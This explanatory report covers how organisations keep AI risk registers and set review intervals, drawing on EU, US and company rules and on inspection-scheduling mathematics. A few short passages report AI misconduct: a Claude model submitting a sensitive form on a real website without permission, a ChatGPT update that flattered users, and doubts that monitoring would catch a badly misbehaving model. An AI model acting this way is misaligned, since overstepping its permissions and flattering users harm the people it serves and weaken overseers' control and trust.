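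Prose has an advantage over a table because outsiders can examine the argument behind a rating. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because its survey evidence was weak. A likelihood score of 3 with no explanation would have given METR no argument to examine. Anthropic also had a Claude model compare part of the August draft with internal records. The model's review described that part as largely faithful but criticised one passage as too reassuring, and Anthropic published the criticism. Checking for omissions this way takes little effort, but the model was reviewing a report about models like itself.

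A risk report is much less useful than a register for daily work. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the August report covered events only up to 15 July, about a month before publication. The owner of a register entry can change it the same afternoon. Anthropic's reports also deliberately leave less extreme harms to other policies, so a chatbot's wrong advice on benefits would not appear in them. A developer needs both a report and a register, but a council needs only the register.

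According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, must approve a report in some cases, including when the company justifies going ahead partly by how little its own model adds to existing risks. This rule depends on the kind of argument the company makes, whereas the council's rules send a single entry upwards when its score is high.

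### Why multiplying scores can mislead

The council's scores run from 1 to 5, but a 4 does not mean twice as much as a 2. Each likelihood level is about ten times as frequent as the one below. Numbers that give only an order are called *ordinal*, and multiplying them can rank risks wrongly. Suppose the council compares two faults:

| | Chance per conversation | Loss per case | Average loss per conversation | Score |
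|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault A | 1 in 20,000 (level 1) | £20,000 (level 5) | £1.00 | 5 |
| Fault B | 1 in 2,000 (level 2) | £200 (level 3) | £0.10 | 6 |

Fault B gets the higher score although fault A does ten times as much damage on average. In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) calls this risk inversion and identifies it as one of 24 problems with such scoring.

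Another is *range compression*, in which very different risks receive similar scores. Repairing the Polish fault cut the failure rate at least fortyfold, from 20% to under 0.5%, but the score fell only from 20 to 12. Estimated cases show the improvement much better. The chatbot's wrong answers to Polish speakers fell from about 90 a month to probably no more than two or three.

Krisper would abandon risk matrices and use measured quantities throughout. Quinn and colleagues also prefer quantities but accept that these are not always available, and they encourage organisations to express risks in money where they can. Expressing an AI system's risks in money can introduce a new error, because a wealthy resident may lose more pounds than a poor one but suffer less.

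The mathematical objection is sound, but it doesn't show that organisations with numerical registers make better decisions. A council can measure how often a chatbot gives wrong answers, but it has little basis for an exact probability that residents will become too dependent on it. Giving such a probability could be more misleading than writing "don't know". A sensible compromise is to record a measured rate with its range wherever one exists, and to use the 1-to-5 levels only to decide who must approve an entry.

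### Entries that nobody owns

If a risk's owner is listed as "IT department", everyone there can assume that a colleague is dealing with it when a trigger goes off. Even a named owner may have changed jobs. Quinn and colleagues distinguish the person responsible for doing the work from the person accountable for the decision, and want the organisation to make both roles clear. In the council, an engineer might maintain the list of Polish terms while the head of benefits is accountable for the risk.

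Risks from a supplier's model are especially likely to have no real owner, since the deployer can't repair the model and the supplier doesn't see the harm. The entry still needs an owner in the council rather than at the supplier, someone who can report the fault, restrict the chatbot or end the contract. The register software can at least compare the list of owners with the staff directory and flag those who have left.

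### Reviews that change only the date

A busy owner can change an entry's review date without examining the risk, which makes the register look current. AISI's July 2026 incident showed the danger of not re-examining an old judgement.

A *change log* makes an empty review easier to spot. It records who changed what, when and why, and keeps the earlier version. The council's line for July might read: "Polish likelihood lowered from 5 to 3. 600 new questions, no errors. Checked by the risk manager." A review that changes nothing also needs a line, listing the evidence the owner looked at. The risk manager can send back a line that contains only "no change".

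Anthropic keeps a public log of this kind for its safety policy. An entry from April 2026 records that the company had met two of its safety goals and replaced one of them with more detailed goals. The log lets outsiders see how the policy has changed, but a company can still give a poor reason for a change.

Updates depend less on an owner's diligence when measured indicators trigger them. Quinn and colleagues recommend indicators that show when a risk is approaching the limit the organisation will tolerate and then trigger a review. The council could check random samples of 500 conversations and reopen the entry whenever a sample contains at least three wrong answers. A sample will cause a false alarm about 1.4% of the time if the true failure rate is 0.1%. If the rate rises to 1%, a single sample has an 88% chance of triggering a review.

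This indicator would be less reliable for the Polish fault, because a sample of 500 contains only about 15 Polish conversations. If the fault returned in full, the chance of an alarm would be about 68%. A separate sample of 50 Polish conversations, with an alarm at two wrong answers, would almost certainly catch it. The register therefore needs a separate threshold for each group it scores.

An indicator can also stop tracking the risk. According to the August report, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company's most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Once a model passes nearly every task, a better model can hardly score higher, so the indicator stays flat while the risk grows. At each review, the owner should check whether the indicator can still register an increase, and replace it if it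 can't.

Some of these remedies are better supported than others. One can calculate, as above, how often a threshold will miss a fault or raise a false alarm, if the people checking the sample recognise wrong answers. The support for change logs and named owners comes from professional practice and examples such as Anthropic's correction. Comparing similar organisations with and without them would provide better evidence, especially if the comparison measured how long faults lasted rather than how complete the registers looked.

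Registers also become hard to use when they grow too long. Quinn and colleagues suggest checking each year for entries that can be archived because there is evidence that the risk has gone or that its safeguards have worked over time. They also recommend searching the archive for risks that have come back. If the council archived its Polish entry and later changed supplier, the new model might confuse the same two payments, and the archived entry would already contain the questions needed to test for this.

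## Which review intervals do laws, codes and company policies set?

The council with the benefits chatbot chose its own review dates, but for developers of the most advanced models, laws, an EU code and their own published policies now set maximum intervals for some reviews. Deployers have far fewer fixed deadlines.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns the Act's broad duties into procedures and dates. The relevant part is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

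Signing the Code is voluntary, but the underlying duties are legally binding. The Commission's AI Office has had powers to enforce them since 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). A company that signs the Code and then skips a review has not necessarily broken the law, but it loses its easiest way to show that it complies with the law.

#### The safety framework: every 12 months

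Each signatory writes a framework that explains how it assesses systemic risks and decides whether they are acceptable. It must assess the framework at least every 12 months after releasing the model, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously weakened the framework or the company's compliance with it. Such grounds include a safeguard that is losing its effect, a major change in how the company develops models, and serious incidents or near misses, including some that involve similar models.

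In the assessment, the company examines whether the framework suits its models now and will suit them over the next 12 months. It also lists each time it failed to follow the framework, with the reasons. Any update needs a version number, a date and a changelog, and the company gives the AI Office access to the new version within five business days.

#### The model report: every six months, with three exceptions

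A model report covers one model, or several closely related ones, and justifies the company's decision to release it. For its most capable models on the market, a signatory must give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. The update has to rest on a full new risk assessment, although the company can reuse any parts of the old one that still hold. It can skip the update in three cases:

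- The model's capabilities, its tendencies and what it is able to access or do have not changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe as, or safer than, a reference model for every systemic risk.

The first exception fits poorly with emergent risks, because a model can stay the same while its users come to trust it too much or find a new way to misuse it. Under the Code, a material change in how people use the model is a reason to update the report even when the six-month rule does not require it, but this works only if the developer notices the change. The six-month rule also stops applying once the developer has released a more capable model, even if millions of people still use the older one.

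Other events that force an early update include serious incidents, near misses, extra training, access to new tools and evidence that the original tests were misleading. When the developer changes a model on purpose, it must finish the assessment and the update before releasing the change. For other triggers, the Code allows "a reasonable amount of time". Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter tests at points it chooses, such as a certain amount of training or a wider release.

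#### Incident reports: 2 to 15 days

The deadline for the first report of a serious incident depends on the harm:

- **2 days** for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- **5 days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model itself
- **10 days** for a death
- **15 days** for serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

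A reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm, even indirectly, is enough to require a report. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks while the case is open, and a final report within 60 days of the case being resolved. The final report must include the analysis of root causes and any pattern of near misses, which the developer can leave out of the first report.

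Suppose someone dies on 1 March after following a model's advice, and the developer learns on 20 March that its model contributed to the death. The first report is due by 30 March and the next by 27 April. If the developer resolves the case on 15 May, the final report is due by 14 July, 135 days after the death.

The time limit starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, so the Code does not directly limit how long detection can take. One of Anthropic's test incidents, described earlier, went unnoticed for about seven months, and none of that time would have counted. To offset the extra time this gives developers that look less carefully, the Code requires signatories to search for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, research papers and social media. Signatories must also make it easier for users and downstream companies to report incidents.

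#### Examples of post-market monitoring

The Code requires "appropriate" monitoring after release and gives 11 examples of how to do it:

- collecting feedback from end users
- offering reporting channels, which may be anonymous
- providing forms for reporting incidents
- running bug bounties
- setting up community-led tests and public leaderboards
- holding frequent dialogues with affected stakeholders
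- watching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media
- supporting studies by universities, civil society, regulators and independent researchers
- analysing logs in ways that protect privacy
- recording breaches of the rules for using the model, and any incidents that follow
- monitoring what outsiders can't see, such as a model's hidden reasoning

A signatory must consider these examples, but it could decide against a bug bounty or a stakeholder dialogue and still comply. The Code sets no interval for any of them, so "frequent" dialogue could mean monthly or annual meetings.

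Under the Code's stricter monitoring rules, a signatory that puts its model into its own products must monitor it there. It must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can't normally delay their findings for more than 30 business days. Outside researchers therefore have firmer rights than ordinary users with complaints.

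### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that decides who gets a loan or a job interview. Article 72 requires the provider, usually the company that built the system, to set up post-market monitoring in proportion to the risk. The provider must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, including data from deployers, to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements.

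Article 72 of the EU AI Act sets no review interval. Providers write their own monitoring plans, so one could choose monthly checks and another annual ones. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* requires the Commission to publish guidance with a template for these plans by 2 September 2027. The template may suggest intervals, but providers would not have to follow it, whereas the original Act would have made the format compulsory.

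These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that entered into force in July, postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027. Systems embedded in products have until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association.

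The law firm White & Case describes the delay as covering the duties in Chapter III of the Act. Article 72 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that the delay does not cover its monitoring duty. But the monitoring is meant to check compliance with Chapter III, so a provider has little to check against before December 2027.

The Act also requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them according to the provider's instructions and to pass on what they find. According to Mills, a deployer takes on the provider's heavier duties if it puts its own brand on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use. A bank that adapted a general chatbot to judge loan applications would therefore need its own monitoring plan.

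### State and federal rules in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose, they must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also publish a report whenever they release a new or substantially modified model.

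Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also follow their own published frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that writes a shorter review interval into its framework can therefore make that voluntary commitment legally binding.

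New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). Under most of the other rules, developers review themselves.

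A developer subject to all these laws can't just follow the one with the shortest deadline, because they define incidents differently. After a death, it might have three days to report in New York, 10 under the EU Code and 15 in California. Its staff would probably need to decide within a day or two which definitions the event meets.

Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, requires federal agencies to monitor "high-impact" AI, such as systems that influence decisions about benefits, and to have people review it periodically. Where appropriate, agencies must also seek feedback from end users and the public. Like the NIST framework, the memorandum lets each organisation set the review interval. The 2024 memorandum it replaced required a human review at least once a year and after significant changes. Both memoranda bind agencies, but they bind the companies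 that sell to them only if a contract passes the duties on.

### What the companies promise

#### Anthropic

Section 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, promises a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports do not follow the release schedule, so a new model doesn't automatically bring a new report. Two events do require a separate analysis of a single model:

- Anthropic releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
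- Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks than those models, either from misalignment or from automating research. It then has 30 days to publish.

Because Anthropic makes both judgements itself, the 30 days start only when the company reaches its conclusion.

Anthropic also promises in the policy that an outside party will review about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures. This review doesn't examine whether Anthropic's models are safe. The board receives quarterly updates on reports from staff who think the company has broken the policy.

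Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate document, so its promise of a Risk Report every six months is probably harder to enforce than if it were in the framework that California requires.

#### OpenAI

In Section 7 of its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to assessing the framework at least every 12 months. Its lawyers can also consider changes in the law, model capabilities, safeguards or industry practice, as well as incidents at other companies. OpenAI counts the 12 months from the dates SB 53 and the EU Code took effect, so the first assessment for SB 53 is due by 1 January 2027. OpenAI names this document as its framework under SB 53, so California could seek a penalty if the company missed its own deadline.

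On model reports, OpenAI promises less than the EU Code asks for. The Code requires an updated report every six months unless an exception applies, whereas OpenAI promises to "determine whether to update" its report every six months. It also words two of the exceptions more loosely:

| | EU Code | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| No change in the model | Capabilities, tendencies and what the model can access or do are unchanged | Capabilities have not "materially" changed |
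| New model on the way | The company will release a more capable model in less than a month | The company plans to release a more capable model in less than a month |

The ChatGPT update of April 2025 shows why the first difference could matter. Its main fault was sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users, and the model had not become much more capable. A change of that kind rules out the exception under the Code's wording but might not under OpenAI's. This is only an illustration, because sycophancy may not have counted as a systemic risk in either document. The published framework is a summary, and the full version that OpenAI gives the AI Office may follow the Code more closely.

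#### Google DeepMind

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every three months of fine-tuning progress and at every sixfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently a developer uses it. A large training run could therefore bring the next test forward. Google also accepted the EU Code's 12-month and six-month limits when it signed the Code in 2025.

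### Has Anthropic kept to its schedule?

Outsiders can check the dates of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which are public, but can't easily tell whether OpenAI is on time in updating the model reports it sends to the AI Office.

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, under the version of the policy that took effect on 24 February. According to ai.rud.is, the second followed on 14 August, about five and a half months later and within the six-month limit. The third is due by 14 February 2027. Anthropic has met the deadline once so far, which is not enough to establish a pattern.

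Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required tests at least every three months. In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and changed the interval to six months. The delay probably did no harm, and Anthropic reported it voluntarily, but the change shows how easily a company can relax a limit it set for itself.

Since July 2026, Anthropic's policy has let a Risk Report describe the state of affairs up to 30 days before its publication. The August report used all 30 days, so its coverage date was 15 July. If the next report is published on the last permitted day, an event on 16 July 2026 might not appear in a Risk Report for 213 days, or about seven months.

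Reports published between the scheduled ones can fill part of this gap. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) is part of a new effort to publish such reports more often. It describes cases such as a Claude model submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic considered the practical effects minimal. A company that published only on fixed dates might have held such cases back for months or left them out.

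Reports published on time can still be wrong. Anthropic later corrected its February rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, 12 weeks after the August report. METR, which had access to extensive private data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed an early-warning threshold. GovAI considers the Risk Reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on the company's self-reporting.

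### The intervals side by side

| Who is bound | What is reviewed or reported | Maximum interval | Triggers | Binding in law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the EU Code | Safety framework | 12 months | Weakened safeguards, serious incidents or near misses, major changes | No, but it is a way to comply with the AI Act |
| Signatories of the EU Code | Report on the most capable models | 6 months, with three exceptions | Changes to the model or its use, incidents, near misses, misleading tests | As above |
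| Signatories of the EU Code | Serious incidents | Updates every 4 weeks; final report 60 days after resolution | First report 2, 5, 10 or 15 days after learning of the model's involvement | The Act requires reporting without undue delay; the exact days come from the Code |
| Providers of high-risk systems in the EU | Performance and compliance | None set | Set in the provider's plan | Yes; main requirements from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products |
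| Large developers under SB 53 | Safety framework | 1 year | Material changes published within 30 days | Yes |
| Large developers under SB 53 | Summary of risks from internal use | 3 months, or another reasonable schedule | – | Yes |
| Developers under SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | – | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Yes |
| Large developers under the RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | – | Report within 72 hours | Yes, from 1 January 2027 |
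| Large developers under SB 315 | Independent audit | 1 year | – | Yes, with audits from 2028 |
| US federal agencies (2025 memorandum) | High-impact AI | None set | Set by the agency | Binds agencies only |
| Anthropic | Risk Report | 6 months | A significantly more capable or riskier model | No |
| Anthropic | Outside check of procedures | About 1 year | – | No |
| OpenAI | Governance framework | 12 months | Changes in law, capabilities, safeguards or industry practice; incidents elsewhere | Yes, through SB 53 |
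| OpenAI | Decision on updating model reports | 6 months | Material changes in capability or risk, serious incidents | No separate legal deadline; linked to the EU Code |
| Google DeepMind (2024 aim) | Model tests | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | Sixfold increase in effective compute | No |

Most of the fixed intervals are between three and 12 months. None of these laws or policies cites evidence that its interval catches more problems than a shorter or longer one would. The intervals may be similar partly because of copying, since OpenAI wrote its framework to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU Code.

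### The case for fixed dates and the case for triggers

The experts who led drafting of the EU Code wanted the Code itself reviewed on a regular schedule, such as every two years, "to increase predictability for providers". They would allow emergency updates only in very rare cases. A company that knows the date can reserve staff and book outside reviewers. A regulator can also see when a report is late, but it may never learn that a company ignored an event that should have triggered a review.

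Anthropic makes a related argument for keeping its Risk Reports separate from its releases. It wants the reports to be more thorough than the documents that accompany each model and to stay applicable for several months, and it argues that a release deadline would make both harder.

Anthropic's experience counts against short intervals. The company found that testing every three months forced its teams to prioritise frequent tests over more comprehensive ones and better methods. Anthropic had an interest in a looser rule, but its explanation is plausible because tests that need specialists can take weeks to design and run. The explanation applies less to Microsoft's advice to test high-risk agents quarterly, because that schedule relies mainly on automated scans.

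The argument for having events trigger reviews is that models and their uses don't change on a timetable. The EU Code calls for updates in response to new capabilities, and it lets developers reuse assessments that are still appropriate. If reviews followed only a six-month schedule, staff could repeat work on an unchanged model in June and then not examine a major July change until December.

Anthropic's test incidents show how a trigger can succeed where a scheduled review fails. The February Risk Report did not include the January 2026 incident because nobody at Anthropic knew about it. The incident came to light only after OpenAI's disclosure in July, and the delay might have been much longer if OpenAI had kept quiet. This also shows the main weakness of triggers, which is that somebody has to notice them. Zvi takes the episode as a reason to doubt Anthropic's assurance that its monitoring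 would catch a badly misbehaving model.

The EU Code and OpenAI's framework therefore combine reviews triggered by a known change with scheduled reviews, which can catch changes nobody noticed. Scheduled reviews are only useful if reviewers look for new evidence. Reviewers who only reread the existing file in February would also have missed the January incident.

A company can also redefine its own triggers. On 8 July 2026, a week before the coverage date of its August report, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research. The new wording clarifies that a model has not crossed the threshold if AI is greatly speeding up research but overall progress stays constant or slows for other reasons. Anthropic said the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and has been hard to define. Once a model crosses it, outside review becomes compulsory if the Risk Report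 is heavily redacted.

Zvi expects developers to change a threshold, or find some other way around it, whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening but wants a much higher bar for loosening them, especially when a decision is pending. The EU Code offers a partial remedy. When a signatory releases a model, it must state in its report the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the company must update the report. It can still rewrite the conditions later, but it must explain why in a changelog that the AI Office can read.

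## How should an organisation choose its own intervals?

If the law doesn't set a review interval, an organisation can calculate one from what a review costs and how much harm a hidden problem does. Engineers do this for machines whose failures stay hidden until somebody inspects them. *Determining Checkout Intervals for Systems Subject to Random Failures* (Kamins, 1960) works out how often to check such equipment, and *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) compares several later methods.

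### The square-root rule

Suppose an organisation reviews its system every T years and each review costs c. New problems arise at a rate of r a year, and each one does harm worth h a year until somebody finds it. For now, suppose that every review finds every problem.

The organisation holds 1/T reviews a year, so it spends c/T on them. A problem is equally likely to start at any time between two reviews, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval, or T/2. The textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* gives the same average. With r problems a year, the harm comes to rhT/2, and the total is

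yearly cost = c/T + rhT/2

A longer interval makes reviews cheaper but lets problems run for longer. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

−c/T² + rh/2 = 0, so T = √(2c / (rh))

At this interval, the organisation spends as much on reviews as it loses to undetected problems. Kaio and Osaki give an equivalent formula for the number of inspections per unit of time.

For the council's benefits chatbot, suppose a full review costs £20,000, which pays for a red-team round in all six languages and a check of every register entry. Four new problems arise each year, and each costs residents £160,000 a year while it lasts, for example because 40 households lose £4,000 each. These figures are invented, but they give

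T = √(2 × 20,000 / (4 × 160,000)) = √0.0625 = 0.25 years

The best interval is therefore three months.

| Interval | Yearly cost of reviews | Yearly harm from undetected problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | £240,000 | £27,000 | £267,000 |
| 1.5 months | £160,000 | £40,000 | £200,000 |
| 3 months | £80,000 | £80,000 | £160,000 |
| 6 months | £40,000 | £160,000 | £200,000 |
| 12 months | £20,000 | £320,000 | £340,000 |

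Annual reviews would cost more than twice as much as quarterly ones, but an interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the cost by only 25%. Rough estimates are therefore good enough. If the council's estimate of the harm is off by a factor of four, its interval will be off by a factor of two. Kaio and Osaki similarly compared an exact method with three simpler ones. The costs in their worked example differed by less than 0.5%, and they recommended using whichever method was convenient.

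The square-root rule can be badly wrong for some machines. Baker (1990), in *How Often Should a Machine be Inspected?*, calculates the exact best interval for a machine that earns $1,000 a day, breaks down once in 100 days on average, and costs $100 to inspect and $5,000 to mend. It is 4.66 days, and the rule gives 4.5. But if an inspection cost $90,000, the best interval would be 468 days, and the rule gives 134. The rule fails here because a machine that has already stopped can't stop again. It can still hold for a chatbot at long intervals, because a chatbot can develop a second fault while the first is still present.

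### What changes the answer

Problems might arise four times as often after the council connects the chatbot to residents' records or adds several new benefits at once. The best interval would then halve to six weeks.

Good reporting channels have the opposite effect. Suppose residents' reports promptly expose half of the problems, leaving two a year for the reviews to find. The best interval then lengthens to about 4.2 months, and the yearly cost falls from £160,000 to about £113,000. Such a channel is worth up to £47,000 a year to the council and its residents, a figure the council can compare with the savings from any proposed cut to the staff who read complaints.

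The benefit of reports depends on how promptly they arrive. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* deals with systems that fail before they show symptoms. If residents take a month to notice a problem and report it, quarterly reviews will find some of those problems first. The mean delay for this half of the problems then falls from 45 days to about 25, rather than to zero. Reports that take longer than three months don't help.

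The problems that residents don't report may also be worse than the ones they do, because people are slow to notice a benefit that nobody told them to claim. If each unreported problem costs £320,000 a year instead of £160,000, the best interval is three months again. The council shouldn't lengthen its interval just because it receives a lot of reports.

The result also depends on whose losses the council counts. The council pays for the reviews, but residents bear most of the harm. If it counted only its own losses, perhaps a tenth of the total, the formula would give an interval of about nine and a half months, and the council would save money at its residents' expense. A private company has a stronger incentive to count only its own losses. Where a law or contract sets a maximum interval, an organisation can use the formula only to choose a shorter one.

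### Reviews that miss problems

No real review finds everything. Suppose each review finds any given problem with probability p. The first review comes T/2 after the problem starts, on average. A problem needs 1/p reviews on average before one of them finds it, so it has to wait for another 1/p − 1 intervals after that first review. The mean delay is

T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

With quarterly reviews and p = 0.5, the delay is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 months, three times as long as with perfect reviews. All four reviews in a year would miss one problem in 16, which would still be there at the end of the year.

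The best interval becomes

T = √(2pc / ((2 − p)rh))

which is about 1.7 months for the chatbot. Kaio and Osaki derive the same correction, and *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* solves a more general version in which the tests take time and failures can follow any pattern.

Improving each review can save more than reviewing more often. At p = 0.5, the total annual cost is £320,000 with quarterly reviews and about £277,000 with reviews every 1.7 months. If the council instead kept the quarterly interval but spent £30,000 on each review, adding native speakers and benefits experts, and this raised p to 0.9, the total would be about £218,000. This reasoning is consistent with Anthropic's complaint that three-monthly tests had crowded out better methods, though the company published no detection rates to support it.

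The formula also assumes that each review has an independent chance of finding the problem. A review that tests only in English may miss a fault that appears only in Polish every time it is repeated. Reviews might then find half of all problems within three months and never find the other half, although the average p would still be 0.5. Organisations can reduce this risk by changing the scenarios and testers, but not by shortening the interval. Microsoft similarly warns against rerunning the same fixed set of attacks indefinitely.

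The council can estimate p by having engineers put 20 old faults back into a test copy of the chatbot, without telling the reviewers which ones, and counting how many the review finds. If it finds 10, p is about 0.5, although with so few faults it could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.73. The estimate is probably too high, because faults that somebody has already found tend to be easier to find.

If a month passes between testing the chatbot and fixing what the tests found, every problem lasts a month longer, which costs about £53,000 a year. The delay costs the same whether reviews are monthly or annual, so it doesn't change the best interval, but it is a good reason to fix serious faults before the report is complete.

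### When the rule is a poor guide

#### Nobody knows the rate

A new system has no record from which to estimate r. Even after a year in which the council found four problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 10.2 a year, which would put the best interval between 1.9 and 5.7 months. Costs change slowly around the best interval, so quarterly reviews would cost at most 22% more than the ideal anywhere in that range. The council can therefore start with quarterly reviews and correct the interval later.

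A year without any new problems is weak evidence too. By the rule of three, it rules out only rates above three a year, and a rate of three gives a best interval of 3.5 months. The council would need three such years to show that the rate was below one a year, which would support six-monthly reviews, and 12 to support annual ones. This method is cautious because the true rate is probably lower than the upper bound, but it is less cautious if the reviews missed problems, since it assumes they would have found them.

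Engineers have other ways to set intervals when the failure rate is unknown. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* includes a minimax solution, which chooses the schedule whose worst possible result is least bad. In 1996, the US Federal Railroad Administration published a procedure for large groups of similar equipment. Inspectors count the failed units they find during an initial interval, then calculate a new interval that keeps the share of failed units below a chosen limit, at a chosen level of confidence. A government department with 100 similar chatbots might adapt this procedure, but a single chatbot produces too few failures for the calculation.

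#### The harm is catastrophic or irreversible

In the formula, harm builds up steadily and stops when somebody finds the problem. That is reasonable for households that miss out on a benefit, because the council can often pay them later. It is wrong for a death or a leak of residents' medical details, where most of the harm happens at once and finding the cause a week later doesn't undo it. Entering a very large number for h in these cases would make the interval depend almost entirely on an invented figure.

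Nakagawa (1980) takes a different approach to a standby generator, which may fail without anyone knowing until the power goes out. Staff check it often enough to keep the probability that it has failed below a fixed limit. The same method suits an AI system's most important safeguards. Suppose the benefits chatbot gives a helpline number and alerts a member of staff when a resident mentions suicide, and that this safeguard breaks about once every two years, usually because of a software change. Just before a check, the chance that it is broken is roughly its failure rate multiplied by the interval. To keep this below 1%, the council needs

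T = 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 years

or about a week. A daily automatic test would bring the chance down to about 0.14%. Nobody has to put a price on a life to do this calculation, but somebody still has to decide that 1% is acceptable.

Even a perfect daily test can only show that the safeguard works. No review interval is short enough for a system that could cause a disaster on its first day, so the organisation has to prevent the disaster before release or leave the feature out.

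#### Problems arrive with updates

The formula also assumes that problems start at random times, but many arrive together when somebody changes the system.

When problems come from model updates, the timing of reviews can matter much more than their number. Suppose the chatbot's four yearly problems come from four quarterly updates. If the council holds each review the day before an update, each problem runs for three months and the yearly cost is £240,000. If it holds the same four reviews a week after each update, and they find every problem, the yearly cost is about £92,000.

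Some problems still take time to appear after an update, emerging only once residents have changed what they ask or come to trust the answers more. Kaio and Osaki's version of the formula allows the failure rate to change over time. If problems arise four times as often in the month after an update, the council should check twice as often that month. Its contract should therefore require the supplier to give notice of updates.

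### How drug regulators space their reviews

EU medicines law has a schedule that becomes less demanding as experience grows. Companies send regulators periodic safety reports, which reassess whether a medicine's benefits still outweigh its risks. Under Article 107c of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), the standard intervals are:

| Stage | Maximum interval between reports |
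|---|---|
| Authorised but not yet on sale | 6 months |
| First two years on sale | 6 months |
| Next two years | 1 year |
| After that | 3 years |

A medicine on this schedule has eight reports in its first ten years on sale, four of them in the first two. Regulators can also demand an immediate report at any time. The standard schedule will probably change, because the EU has just reformed its medicines laws. According to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), an announcement from a European network for research on children's medicines, most of the new provisions will apply from December 2028.

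Lengthening the intervals makes sense under the square-root rule if new problems become rarer. Moving from six months to three years makes the interval six times as long, which would be right if the yearly harm from new problems had fallen to a thirty-sixth of its original level and a report still cost the same. The Directive doesn't contain this reasoning, so its intervals may be as much a matter of judgement as those for AI.

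Regulators can depart from the standard schedule. The European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s *Periodic safety update reports (PSURs)* explains that a list of intervals for individual substances overrides the standard one. The agency updates the list monthly, but a change normally takes effect six months later. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* gives the criteria for these intervals. They include how much safety information exists, how many people take the medicine, whether children or pregnant women are likely to take it, and signs of misuse or dependency. These criteria all have obvious equivalents for a chatbot.

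Reports may also become more frequent after a significant change to a medicine, such as when regulators approve it for a new disease or in a form that more patients will take. The comparison with AI is weaker here, because most medicines contain the same active substance for decades and evidence about it can build up over that time. If the council's supplier replaces the model every six months, the evidence about the old model only partly applies to the new one. If the medicines schedule restarted with each new model, the chatbot would never get beyond six-monthly reports.

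Some experience does carry over. The council still knows which benefits residents confuse, which languages cause trouble and which questions exposed earlier faults. It may therefore find problems faster in the fifth model than in the first, but finding them faster doesn't mean the fifth model has fewer.

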